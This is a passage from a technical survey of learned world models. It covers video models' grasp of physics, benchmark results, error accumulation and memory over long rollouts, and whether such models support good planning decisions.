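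The networks encoded the direction of motion across dozens of dimensions, and changing it required a coordinated edit to many of them. This encoding shared almost nothing with the part of the representation that separated possible videos from impossible ones, although both judgments depended on some of the same attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a video. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the networks use distributed, task-specific representations rather than the compact, reusable variables of a physics engine.

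This is good evidence against a game engine inside these two encoders. It doesn't rule one out in other networks, particularly those trained to predict the results of actions, since neither encoder had to control anything. The result resembles the local rules in Othello-GPT. Those rules share a representation of the board, though, while the two tasks here don't appear to share even the direction of motion. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) builds on the VideoMAE findings by editing the network's internal representations while it runs.

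Comparing forms across many models is slow because researchers have had to rewrite their tools for each one. Tools for language models assume a sequence of text, with no actions or imagined futures. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldModelLens, an open-source toolkit meant to avoid this rewriting. Each world model has to provide four functions, which encode an observation, advance the state, give the starting state and sample a latent state. Models can also declare optional parts, such as a decoder or a reward predictor. The same code for probes, patching and other analyses should then run on Dreamer, PlaNet, IRIS and several other families.

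So far Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated their toolkit in depth only on I-JEPA, which predicts the embeddings of missing parts of still images. They ranked image patches by how much attention the predictor gave them and by how much they affected its prediction, according to a gradient-based measure. The two rankings were essentially unrelated in three of the predictor's four layers, so attention is a poor guide to what this model relies on. Attaching the toolkit without using it slowed the model by about 12%, and recording every activation made it nearly seven times slower.

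I-JEPA doesn't take actions as input or predict the future, so this demonstration leaves the toolkit's most distinctive features untested. Challagundla and colleagues describe the software as an early version, and some of the models it supports are re-creations rather than the original trained networks. The toolkit can replay an episode with an edited activation and follow the predicted future. But *RolloutFaith* (2026) points out that existing evaluations, including WorldModelLens, don't edit an internal representation once and then measure the effect on the model's later predictions.

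In the key-and-door room, such a test would change "no key" to "key" in the latent state at one step, then let the model run without further edits. If the model has a reusable fact about the key, it should predict that the door opens when the agent reaches it ten steps later. If the edit changes the next prediction but its effect then fades, the probe has probably found a trace of the key that the dynamics don't carry forward.

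## Does predicting video teach physical rules?

Researchers can also test a network without looking inside it, by showing it the start of an event and checking what it predicts will happen next. Many of these tests are about physics, where supporters and critics of video prediction expect different results.

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, describe the debate over whether predicting video teaches physical rules. Supporters argue that a network can't keep predicting the next frame correctly unless it learns how objects move and fall, so more video and larger networks should teach it more physics. The survey *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls video generation a "direct and comprehensive pathway" to world models. Critics reply that a network can make realistic videos by reproducing common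 patterns from its training data. They add that a network that watches but never acts has great difficulty telling causes from coincidences.

Both sides expect good videos of ordinary scenes, so the useful tests are the ones with unfamiliar scenes.

### Balls in a two-dimensional world

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues made their training videos with a simulator, so they knew exactly what their networks had seen. Each video showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball flying through the air and falling. A diffusion model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. Software then located the balls in the generated frames and compared their speeds with the correct ones.

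Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, larger networks trained on more videos made more accurate predictions. For the rolling ball, whose speed ranged from about 1 to 4, the average error in speed fell from 0.022 for a small network trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a 310-million-parameter network trained on 3 million. Even a perfect video would show an error of 0.010, because the measuring software is slightly inaccurate.

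Outside that range, the same large network had an error of 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized network had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, and a larger network did no better. The rule here is only that the ball keeps moving at the same speed.

A third kind of test recombined familiar things. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as jars, bars and sticks, which fell and knocked into each other. That allows 70 combinations, and Kang and colleagues kept ten of them out of training. People then judged how many of the generated videos looked physically wrong:

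| Combinations in training | Wrong, familiar combinations | Wrong, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Each training combination had 100,000 videos, so the improvement came from adding combinations rather than more examples of each. Network size also mattered, because a smaller network trained on all 60 combinations got 24% of the new ones wrong.

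This third result is probably the most relevant to real video, where most new scenes rearrange familiar things. But the out-of-range errors show that a network can recombine familiar events well without having a general rule.

### Copying from similar cases

Kang and colleagues then examined the networks' errors. They trained one network on balls with speeds between 2.5 and 4 and tested it on slower ones. In the generated videos, the slow balls tended to speed up towards the training range. When the training set also included mirror images, in which balls moved left, a slow ball moving right would sometimes turn round.

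The researchers call this "case-based" behaviour, in which the network imitates the closest training example instead of applying a rule. But a slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to any ball moving left, so the result is clearer evidence of interference from training examples than of a search for the nearest one. The networks could also interpolate. When the gap in the training speeds was narrow, they usually got the speeds inside it right.

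Another experiment tested which features the networks used to match a new scene to an old one. In one version, the training videos showed only red balls and blue squares. When the network was given frames of a blue ball, it immediately turned the ball into a square in the video it generated, and it turned a red square into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests, so colour took priority over shape. Similar comparisons of other pairs of features showed that colour came first, then size, velocity and shape.

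Two rules fit every one of those training videos: objects keep their shape, and red things are round. A few videos of red squares would have shown the network which rule was right, but more videos of red balls and blue squares would still have fit both. WorldCoder could make the same kind of mistake if its agent had tried to use the key only when it had one. The experiment shows that these networks don't prefer the rule a person would choose, but the ambiguous training data also contributed to the error.

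The networks were also small and trained only on simple animations. Commercial video generators train on far more varied footage, but outsiders rarely know what it contains, so they can't tell which scenes are outside its range.

### Comparing generated video with real footage

Motamed and colleagues dealt with this by filming unusual events, such as a row of dominoes falling with a rubber duck standing in the middle. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 scenarios, which *GEOPHYS* (2026) breaks down as 38 on solid objects, 15 on fluids, 8 on optics, 3 on heat and 2 on magnetism. A video model receives a description and either the first three seconds or a single frame, and generates the next five seconds.

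Four measures compare the predicted video with the real recording: where things move, where and when they move, how much movement there is in each place, and how far the pixels differ. Because real events never repeat exactly, the researchers filmed everything twice and set the score so that comparing the two real takes gives 100.

These measures are strict. Suppose a ball 10 cm wide rolls across the table, and the generated ball takes a parallel path 5 cm to one side. The two tracks share a strip 5 cm wide and together cover 15 cm, so their overlap is only 0.33. Two real takes overlap by 0.68 on average, so this video would get about half marks for location, even though nothing about the motion is physically wrong.

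Google's VideoPoet had the highest physics score in January 2025, at 29.5. OpenAI's first Sora had the lowest, at 10.0, yet its videos looked the most real. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly picked the generated video from a pair only 56% of the time for Sora, compared with 87% for one version of Google's Lumiere. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores. But with only eight models, a correlation would need to be above about 0.7 to be significant, so this isn't strong evidence that the two are unrelated. Sora also lost points for cutting between camera angles, which is a failure to follow instructions, not a physics error.

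Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the benchmark and found unclear descriptions for 69 of its 198 test clips. They rewrote these, adapted all the prompts to each model's guidelines, removed accidental movements from the recordings and changed the scoring so that every clip counts equally. Six newer models, each starting from a single frame, scored as follows on the cleaned recordings:

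| Model | Original prompts | Improved prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-N | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

These numbers aren't comparable with the 29.5 from 2025, but Rädsch and colleagues also report results with the original scoring, recordings and prompts. On that basis, the best score from a single frame rose from 22.8 in January 2025 to 35.4 for Wan 2.2, and a single run of Sora 2 in October 2025 reached 42.8. This is real progress, but even the best of these scores is less than half of what a second real take would score.

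Sora 2's scores also show how much results can change for reasons that have little to do with physics. With the new scoring and original prompts, the model scored 40.6 in October 2025, 16.0 in December and 15.7 the following April. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop but didn't explain it. Better prompts then raised the score by 11 points, largely because the camera moved less.

### Other ways to score physics

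Human judges are more likely to accept a video that differs from the real recording but is still physically possible. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it obeys, including that objects don't float or pass through one another. This scoring can catch a floating key but would probably miss a key that falls 20% too slowly.

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure motion more directly. *WorldBench* (2026) uses clips that each test one concept. For its simulated clips, it scores how well the predicted objects overlap with the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Cosmos-1, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.37 for a bouncing ball over 33 frames and 0.16 over 121 frames. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measures quantities such as positions and angles in the generated video and checks whether they satisfy the relationship that physics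 requires, so it doesn't need a reference video. Across 40 tasks and eight video models, it found a gap between how coherent the videos were over time and how well they did on the physical tests.

For interactive models, the video also has to respond correctly to what the user does. *WBench* (2026) contains 289 cases with 1,058 turns of interaction, and scores physics separately from picture quality, consistency and how well the model follows the setting and the user's actions. In *WMEval*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) run the same series of actions in a world model and a Unity simulation, using the simulator's state as the reference. They report substantial errors that the usual measures of visual similarity don't reveal. Some of them work at Unity, which sells the engine, but the comparison is sensible because the correct state is known at every step.

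### Surprise at impossible events

Researchers can also test a network without having it generate video. Psychologists show infants a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measure which one the infants look at longer. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this violation-of-expectation method to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They measured surprise as the network's prediction error, the distance between the predicted and actual embeddings.

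The network gets a pair of videos right if its average surprise is higher for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on the public development set of the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that accept video and had to pick the impossible one.

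V-JEPA did well at detecting objects that vanished, changed shape or hung unsupported in the air. But on GRASP, it was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting objects that changed colour, passed through each other or failed to move when hit. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a network might need to handle objects itself to learn how they interact. An opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), raises a similar possibility.

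The weak result on colour contrasts with the diffusion models in the two-dimensional world, which preserved colour more reliably than any other feature. LeWorldModel, which also predicts embeddings, reacted less to a colour change than to an object that jumped to a new place. Networks that predict embeddings may retain less about colour, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

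Meta researchers, some of whom had worked on the V-JEPA study, then made a harder test called *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It consists of 1,416 realistic videos made with a game engine, and the camera moves in many of them. The videos come in groups of four. In one group, a ball rolls along a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or carries straight on. Carrying straight on is possible only without the obstacle, so a network can't succeed by always rating the same kind of motion as less plausible.

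| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

The networks' scores are, if anything, too high, because Bordes and colleagues tried many settings for most of them and reported the best. The language models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. IntPhys 2 hides objects for longer than earlier tests did, while V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. Some of V-JEPA's failures may therefore come from losing information about the object rather than from lacking a rule about it.

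### When a bad video hides knowledge and a good one doesn't show it

A video model can fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. Its decoder might be unable to draw the right result. Kang and colleagues ruled this out in their experiments by checking that their autoencoder could accurately compress and restore correct videos. The prompt may also cause the failure, as it partly did for Sora 2.

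Sampling is harder to rule out, because a diffusion model produces one possible future at a time and a bad clip might be an unlucky draw. If a model gets an event right in 20% of its samples, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 89%. *GEOPHYS* uses this by generating several videos and selecting the most plausible one. But when physics allows only one result, a model that gives it a probability of 20% has not learned the rule well, even if a good selector can find the right clip. Researchers should therefore report how often a model is right as well as its best attempt.

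Surprise tests avoid decoding and sampling, but they have a similar weakness. A pixel predictor's error includes all the texture it predicted incorrectly, which could hide the effect of a missing ball. VideoMAEv2's low score may therefore be partly due to how surprise is measured.

A good clip, in turn, might only show that the model recalled its training data. Lumiere turned a red pool table green, presumably because most pool tables in its training data were green. A correct video of a green table would therefore have been weak evidence that it had used the given frames. The prompt can also reveal the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall only because the text said it would. Rädsch and colleagues wanted prompts that don't reveal the result, but even they rewrote one to say that a ball "hits the rubber duck". This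 removes an ambiguity about the ball's speed, but also reveals part of what the model is supposed to predict.

Pairs of scenes that differ in one cause are better evidence of whether a model has learned physical rules. Physics-IQ includes one scene in which a kettlebell falls on a pillow and another in which a piece of paper does. A model that reproduces a typical pillow video should get at least one of them wrong.

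The clearest way to separate a rule from recall is to change a quantity such as gravity beyond its training range. Kang and colleagues varied speed and size but kept gravity constant. Suppose a network trains on falling objects with gravity between half and twice the Earth's, and then sees the start of a fall on the Moon. Three frames contain enough information, because if y₀, y₁ and y₂ are the distances fallen and δ is the time between frames, then

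y₂ − 2y₁ + y₀ = gδ²

A network that had learned the rule would predict that a key takes 1.0 seconds to fall 80 cm. One that used the weakest gravity from its training would predict about 0.6 seconds.

Mass needs a different test because it isn't visible. In the two-dimensional world all balls had the same density, so a network could use size as a substitute for mass. A better test would show a collision between two balls of equal size, whose speeds afterwards reveal which is heavier. The network would then have to predict a second collision between them. If a ball three times as heavy hits a stationary one head-on and no energy is lost, it keeps half its speed and the other moves off at one and a half times the original speed. A network that judged mass by size would predict that the first ball stops. The orbit experiment in a later section applies the same idea to planets.

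### Form, or data and scale?

Training on more combinations greatly reduced the errors on new combinations, but more data and larger networks did little to reduce errors at speeds outside the training range. V-JEPA also depended heavily on its training videos. It scored close to chance on IntPhys after training only on short clips of hand movements, but over 70% on every property after training on just 128 hours of varied tutorial videos.

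Kang and colleagues tested only diffusion models, so these results don't show whether another form would have done better. A latent-state model trained on the same videos of balls might also have failed at new speeds. A line of code that adds the speed to the position at every step would work at any speed, but only because a person or a language model supplied the rule.

The comparison between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 comes closest to testing whether a model's form affects what it learns about physics. Garrido and colleagues conclude from it that predicting embeddings is what matters, but the two networks had different training data. Results from Cosmos-4B also complicate that conclusion. Cosmos generates video by predicting in a space that an autoencoder learned by restoring pictures, yet it scored 85% on IntPhys, almost the same as V-JEPA 2. This suggests that predicting in some compressed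 space may be enough for IntPhys, the easier test, whether or not the space was learned by predicting embeddings. On IntPhys 2, no form has a convincing lead.

A fairer test would train a video-like model and a JEPA on the same simulated videos with the same computing power, then compare them on speeds, masses and gravity absent from those videos. A small probe could read the objects' positions from each model's predicted states, so that picture quality would not affect the comparison.

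## Does the state survive a long rollout?

Most of the physics tests cover only a few seconds. A model that does well on them can still go wrong over minutes, because each prediction in a rollout becomes an input to the next.

### Why errors accumulate

Suppose a model adds a small error ε at every step, and each step also multiplies whatever error is already there by L. After n steps the total error is

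Eₙ = ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

If L is 1, the error after 30 steps is 30ε. If L is 1.05, the error is 66ε after 30 steps and about 2,600ε after 100. If L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 10ε. The environment largely determines L. A pole balanced on its end has an L above 1, because a slight lean soon becomes a large one. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl has an L below 1, because it ends up in the same place wherever it starts.

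In a learned model, ε itself can also grow as predictions drift away from the training data. GameNGen addresses this problem by adding noise to past frames.

A model can also lose a fact such as whether a door is locked, even though such a fact doesn't drift in this way. Suppose the agent in the key-and-door room sees that the door is locked, then turns away for two minutes, or 2,880 steps at 24 frames a second. If the model has to copy the door's status from each step to the next, and has an independent chance p of getting it wrong each time, it makes no mistake with probability (1 − p)²⁸⁸⁰. For that probability to be at least 90%, p must be no more than about 1 in 27,000. A model that copied the status correctly 99.9% of the time would keep it for the full two minutes only about 6% of the time.

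A real network's errors are probably not independent. It might hold one fact for thousands of steps and lose another every time, for example because most doors in its training data were closed. It also might not need to copy the fact at all. If it still has a frame that shows the door, it can look up the door's status once, when the agent turns back.

A program stores the door's status in a variable, which keeps its value until a rule changes it. But if the real door swings shut after ten seconds and the program has no rule for this, every rollout in which the agent opens the door and waits longer than that will be wrong. Averaging many rollouts won't help, because they all contain the same mistake.

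### How far ahead latent models predict

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured how quickly rollouts go wrong in three latent-state models, DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2. TD-MPC2 has no decoder and learns its latent state partly from rewards, as MuZero does. The tasks were to swing a pendulum upright, to swing up a pole by moving the cart it hangs from, and to bring the tip of a two-joint arm to a target. They trained each model on camera images and, separately, on the simulator's true state, which is only three to six numbers in these tasks.

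Each model then received the start of 1,000 new episodes of random actions, and had to predict the rest from the actions alone. The researchers compared the latent state ẑ that it predicted with the latent state z that its own encoder produced from what really happened:

score = 1 − Σ ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ ‖z − z̄‖²

Here z̄ is the average latent state across episodes at that step. A perfect model scores 100%, and one that always predicts the average scores 0%. The baseline for comparison just repeats the starting state.

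The predictions got worse with time in both versions, but faster for the models that learned from images, whose scores approached that of the baseline. On the cart and pole, their predictions had visibly left the real path within 30 steps, which is less than a second. After ten steps on that task, the scores were:

| Model | True state | Images | Images plus true velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95% | 64% | 38% |
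| TD-MPC2 | 97% | 30% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | 100% | 97% | 100% |

These scores aren't a fair ranking of the models. Half of LeWorldModel's training data came from the same kind of random play as the test, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own attempts at the task. The gap between a model's scores with true states and with images is more informative, since the test was the same for both versions.

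Velocity explains part of that gap. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained probes to read positions and velocities from the latent states, and compared their errors with those of a probe trained on shuffled answers. For positions, the error was mostly 0–7% of the shuffled probe's, whether the model had learned from images or true states. For velocities it was 3–22%, and the models trained on images did much worse than those trained on true states, probably because they had to infer speed from successive images.

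The last column of the table shows results when the models received the true velocities along with the images, but only up to the start of the rollout. This helped TD-MPC2 a great deal but didn't help DreamerV3, possibly because the velocity reached the part of DreamerV3 that processes new frames but not the part that forecasts without them.

The form of the input also matters, even when no information is missing. In one test, LeWorldModel's encoder received the true state after up to three layers of reversible scrambling. The model could still swing the pole up with one layer, but not with two or three.

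Good task performance can hide these failures. A version of TD-MPC2 given a single image and the true velocities scored only 5% after 30 steps, but still earned a reward of 865, compared with 878 for the version that had the true state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that its policy and value networks may make up for a poor transition model. An agent that gets a new frame at every step can also correct its state before the errors grow. LeWorldModel shows the opposite pattern. Trained on images, it scored 97% after ten steps but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 from true states. It had no trained policy, and swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps.

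A model can score low even when its dynamics are correct. When the researchers used the simulator's exact dynamics and added noise only to the encoder, the score fell sharply, though the reward could stay high. They present these results as counterexamples from three simple tasks, not as evidence about every latent-state model. The study also covers motion over less than a second, so it doesn't test whether a model can remember a door for two minutes.

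### How video models remember

The simplest way to remember more is to keep more frames, but this soon takes a lot of computation. GameNGen divides each frame into 1,280 patches. A model that kept one token per patch for two minutes, at 24 frames a second, would have to search about 3.7 million tokens for each new frame. *ReWorld* (2026) describes a conflict between following the user's controls, which needs only a short history, and remembering places, which needs an unlimited one.

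A model can instead compress its history. WorldPlay2, an open model released in October 2026, summarises past frames in a smaller set of what its developers call memory tokens, so it can draw on old scenes without processing every old frame in full. According to DonanımHaber's *WorldPlay2, görselleri içinde özgürce dolaşabileceğiniz dünyalara dönüştürüyor*, a Turkish news report, the user supplies one picture and a short description, then moves around with the keyboard. The system builds on a video generator with 14 billion parameters and produces 16 frames a second on eight of Nvidia's H20 chips.

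In the key-and-door room, two minutes at that speed is 1,920 frames. If the agent takes the key, opens the door and walks away, the open door would probably survive compression because it changes a large part of the picture. The empty square where the key was is only a few pixels. A compressor that learns to preserve the general look of the room might lose it, and the key could then reappear when the agent comes back. DonanımHaber reports that the memory tokens make places look more consistent on a second visit, but gives no measurements of how long this lasts.

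The first version of the system used retrieval. *WorldPlay* (2025) describes a model that selects past frames by what the camera could see, which it works out from the camera's position and direction. When the agent turns back to the door, the system gives the video model earlier frames whose field of view overlaps with the new one. It also adjusts how the model treats the age of these frames, because old frames otherwise tend to lose influence. ReWorld has a similar store of landmarks, indexed by camera pose.

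Retrieval turns the 2,880 copying steps into one lookup, but the lookup can fail. *WorldPlay* acknowledges that its retrieval may pick the wrong frames when objects block the view. For example, a camera behind a pillar might be pointing at the door while its frame shows only the pillar. If the agent saw the door both before and after opening it, frames from the same position will differ, so the system also has to track which is more recent. The first version of WorldPlay generated videos of about 30 seconds, and the paper described extending them to minutes or hours as a significant challenge.

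The last approach is to store the world outside the video model. *PlayGen2* (2026), tested on Doom, keeps a record made up of a 3D grid of which spaces are solid and a separate entry for the player and each other character. A learned model updates the part of the record around the player. A second network draws the view from the record, but its pictures never go back into the record, so a badly drawn door can't change whether the door is open. The learned model can still make a wrong update, and that error will persist.

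Matrix-Game 4.0, from the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, leaves the state and rules to an ordinary game engine, much like Moonlake's system. According to DonanımHaber's *Matrix-Game 4.0, tek bir RTX 5090 ile gerçek zamanlı oyun dünyaları oluşturuyor*, objects that leave the view keep their state because the engine still stores it.

### One minute or several?

Reports on Genie 3 differ over whether it remembers for one minute or several. Parker-Holder and Fruchter give three figures, which measure different things:

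- Visual memory extends back as far as one minute. This is how old a view can be and still influence the current frame.
- Worlds remain "largely consistent for several minutes". This describes the scene as a whole while someone plays.
- The model supports a few minutes of continuous interaction. This is the length of a session, and Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* repeats it.

The Decoder reports the first two figures separately, while the German site heise credits Genie 3 with a memory of several minutes. The figures are compatible. If the player looks at the door every 40 seconds, Genie 3 can base each view of it on the previous one, and the door may stay the same for five minutes. But if the player stays away for 90 seconds, every frame that showed the door is past the one-minute limit. Parker-Holder and Fruchter illustrate consistency with a temple whose trees go in and out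 of view, in frames taken at 0, 20 and 40 seconds, all within that limit. They don't report how often Genie 3 keeps such details consistent.

These limits may not apply to Genie 4, since the Gemini models that supervise its scenes might keep track of a fact after the video model has lost it.

### Does persistence need explicit state?

Genie 3's long-term memory is the best evidence that learned memory could be enough. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call its consistency "an emergent capability", because nobody gave the model a 3D representation. In a Google video that heise describes, a character paints a wall, turns away and looks back, and the paint is still there. So the model can preserve a character's changes in addition to the original scenery, at least briefly and in a video that Google chose to show.

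Some developers claim much more. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) presents a video model with no explicit 3D representation and promises that "the world will never be forgotten". But its demonstrations show scenes to look around in, so they mostly concern appearance. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, claim an unlimited interaction horizon with steady picture quality, but a model could achieve both without preserving the state of any room the player has left.

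In code and game engines, a door that a player opens stays open indefinitely, but developers of purely learned systems admit that theirs do not preserve changes this reliably. *Zing-0.5* (2026) reports a consistency score of 88.5 on the navigation cases in WBench, but lists keeping state and rules consistent as an unsolved problem. A model can score well on navigation despite this problem because a player who only walks around changes nothing that the model would have to remember.

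Learned memory will probably be enough for scenery, but changes that happen out of view are harder. If a candle burns down while the agent is in another room, no past frame shows the shorter candle, so the model can't just retrieve one. It has to update the candle's state while the agent is away, or work out on the agent's return how much has burned. A game engine can do this with a variable and a rule, and a recurrent network could in principle do it with a state that people can't read.

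Returning to a place seen earlier would test whether the state survives a long rollout. *WorldFoundry* (2026) argues that such returns reveal more about memory than moving steadily forward, and that evaluations should separate memory of a scene's appearance from memory of changes caused by actions. *SceneMemBench* (2026) is a benchmark for scene memory in interactive video models.

For the key-and-door room, researchers could run the test in pairs. In one run the agent opens the door before leaving, and in the other it leaves the door closed. In both runs the agent then takes the same route, which gives no clue about the door, and stays away for longer than the model's context. The test should score whether the door is in the correct state when the agent returns, since an image can be very similar overall and still show the door wrong. A model that always draws a closed door would get half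 the runs right. A candle lit before leaving would test whether the model updates objects that are out of view, since the candle should have burned down by the time the agent returns.

Repeating this with longer and longer absences would also help to show how the model remembers. If it copies the door's status from step to step with an independent chance p of flipping it, the proportion of correct doors after n steps is

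½ (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ)

which falls gradually towards one half. If the model looks the status up in stored frames, accuracy should stay roughly level until those frames drop out, then fall abruptly. With an explicit record of the door, it should stay level however long the agent is away.

Simple worlds would allow exact scoring. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) uses game rooms made of 16 by 16 tiles and models that generally hold 128 steps. An absence of 200 steps would exceed that limit, and a program could check every tile when the agent returned.

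## Which forms support good decisions?

A model can keep every fact through a long rollout and still lead an agent to bad decisions. For example, the program for the key-and-door room that left out the "has_key" condition would get nearly every step of a random walk right but mislead a planner. An agent can also do well with a model that predicts poorly. The version of TD-MPC2 whose predictions were almost worthless after 30 steps earned nearly as much reward as the version with the true state.

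To support good decisions, a model has to be right about the situations the planner considers, at least where an error would change the planner's choice. Average accuracy over some other set of situations doesn't measure this.

### A rule that random play misses

When a language model writes a world model as code, developers often accept the program once it reproduces a set of randomly played games. Suppose a rule comes up in 1 of every 1,000 random moves. A test of 200 moves has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of missing it. The planner then searches for the moves that look best in the program, so if leaving out the rule makes a bad move look good, the planner will tend to pick it.

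Javier Aguilar Martín built an example of this in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*. The game, taken from Lehrach and colleagues, is a small form of chess on a 5 by 5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if neither general has been captured after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Without that rule, such a game is a draw. Random players usually lose a general long before then, so the rule decided only 2.5% of their games. In one set of measurements, random play reached the limit in 3% of games and tree search in 43%. In another, random play reached it in 7% and tree search in 28%.

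To measure the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín gave a tree-search planner hand-written code for the game with that rule left out. Its opponent used the same planner with the correct code. Counting draws as half a win, the player without the rule scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% when both players had the correct code. The missing rule therefore lowered the score by about 9 percentage points (95% interval 6.5 to 11.7), even though the faulty code was right about at least 98% of the states its planner visited. When a player without the rule is behind on pieces, it lets the clock run out because its code counts that as a draw.

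GPT-5.4 mini then wrote 20 programs from a description that left the rule out. Nine passed a test on 40 random games, and in all nine cases the rule had never decided a game in the sample. These nine programs scored 34.5%. All 20 programs written from the complete rules passed, and scored 47.1%.

If a rule decides a random game with probability r, and leaving it out costs κ, then the expected loss after a test of N random games is

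κ (1 − r)ᴺ

With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, the test misses the rule 36% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.091 × 0.36, or about 3 percentage points. With 200 games it would miss the rule less than 1% of the time, so a larger random test would have solved this particular problem with little extra computation. Many games don't have the problem. In Connect Four, random play also triggered every rule that a planner could exploit, and a tic-tac-toe program that passed the test was correct in all 5,478 reachable states.

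Testing on more random games becomes impractical when skilled play reaches positions that random play almost never reaches. Aguilar Martín's example is Beacon, an artificial game in which each of two players has a secret type, 0 or 1. At each turn a player has two moves. The player's own type determines which one is safe, and the other loses at once. If both players survive eight turns, each has to guess the other's type, which they can work out from the moves they have seen. Two random players both survive in only one of every 65,536 games on average, so a random test would need about 196,000 games for a 95% chance of reaching the final round.

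Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function for Beacon that was correct until the final round and then gave the wrong type. It passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but the planner that used it lost all 1,200 of its games. When a skilled planner with the true rules played just one of the 2,000 test games, the test revealed the error. Someone who already has the true rules may not need a learned model, but an agent can run a similar test by comparing its model's predictions with what happens as it follows its own plans.

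### Finding the error without being able to fix it

Finding a wrong prediction helps only if the language model can correct the program. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 models 54 examples from real play in which the missing rule had decided the game, but they didn't add it. In 12 more runs, the error messages showed the correct result next to the program's wrong one. None of the 12 programs included the rule, although nine reproduced about 99.9% of the transitions. When the written description included the rule, the language model coded it correctly on the first attempt.

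Aguilar Martín concludes that the language models in these tests translated rules rather than inferring them. The set-up may have encouraged this, because the models had a written description of the game that seemed complete and a handful of examples that contradicted it. Coding agents that receive no description do infer rules, as the ARC-AGI-3 results below show, but they can also choose which actions to try.

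### MuZero away from its usual play

MuZero trains on its own increasingly skilled play, so its model becomes less reliable when a search includes moves that MuZero would seldom make.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the reward that each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the reward the real environment gave. The error grew with the number of steps, even when the agent's own policy chose the actions. They then tried every possible series of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a series, the worse the model predicted its reward.

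This limits how much the agent can learn by planning. To improve, it has to recognise that a policy it doesn't yet follow is better than its own. He et al. tested this by using models saved early in training to evaluate the same agent's later policies, and the errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. An agent in the key-and-door room might always have taken the long way to the key. If its model undervalues the short route because it has hardly any data on that route, searching deeper in the model won't help.

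The researchers also ran MuZero's search without the policy network that normally guides it. The search then treated all actions equally and estimated the value of new states by playing random actions inside the model. In Cart Pole, it still worked somewhat, but much less well than with the real environment's rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. With the guidance restored, searching in the learned model beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the policy network also steered the search towards action sequences that the model predicted more accurately.

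Errors on unfamiliar policies don't contradict the theory of value equivalence, which covers only a chosen set of policies. But the errors on the agent's own policy show that training with a loss based on value equivalence does not necessarily produce a value-equivalent model, even for the policy that supplied the data. He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies. Their three tasks are much simpler than Go or chess, where planning may contribute more. They also expect that training a model to reconstruct observations might help it generalise from little data, but didn't test this.

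### Does a robot need to imagine the future before it acts?

A video model could help a robot in two ways. Learning to predict video might teach the network useful things about motion and contact, or the robot might benefit from generating future frames each time it has to act. Most world action models do both, so their success doesn't show which one matters.

Many of these systems choose actions according to

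p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) p(a | o, l, v) dv

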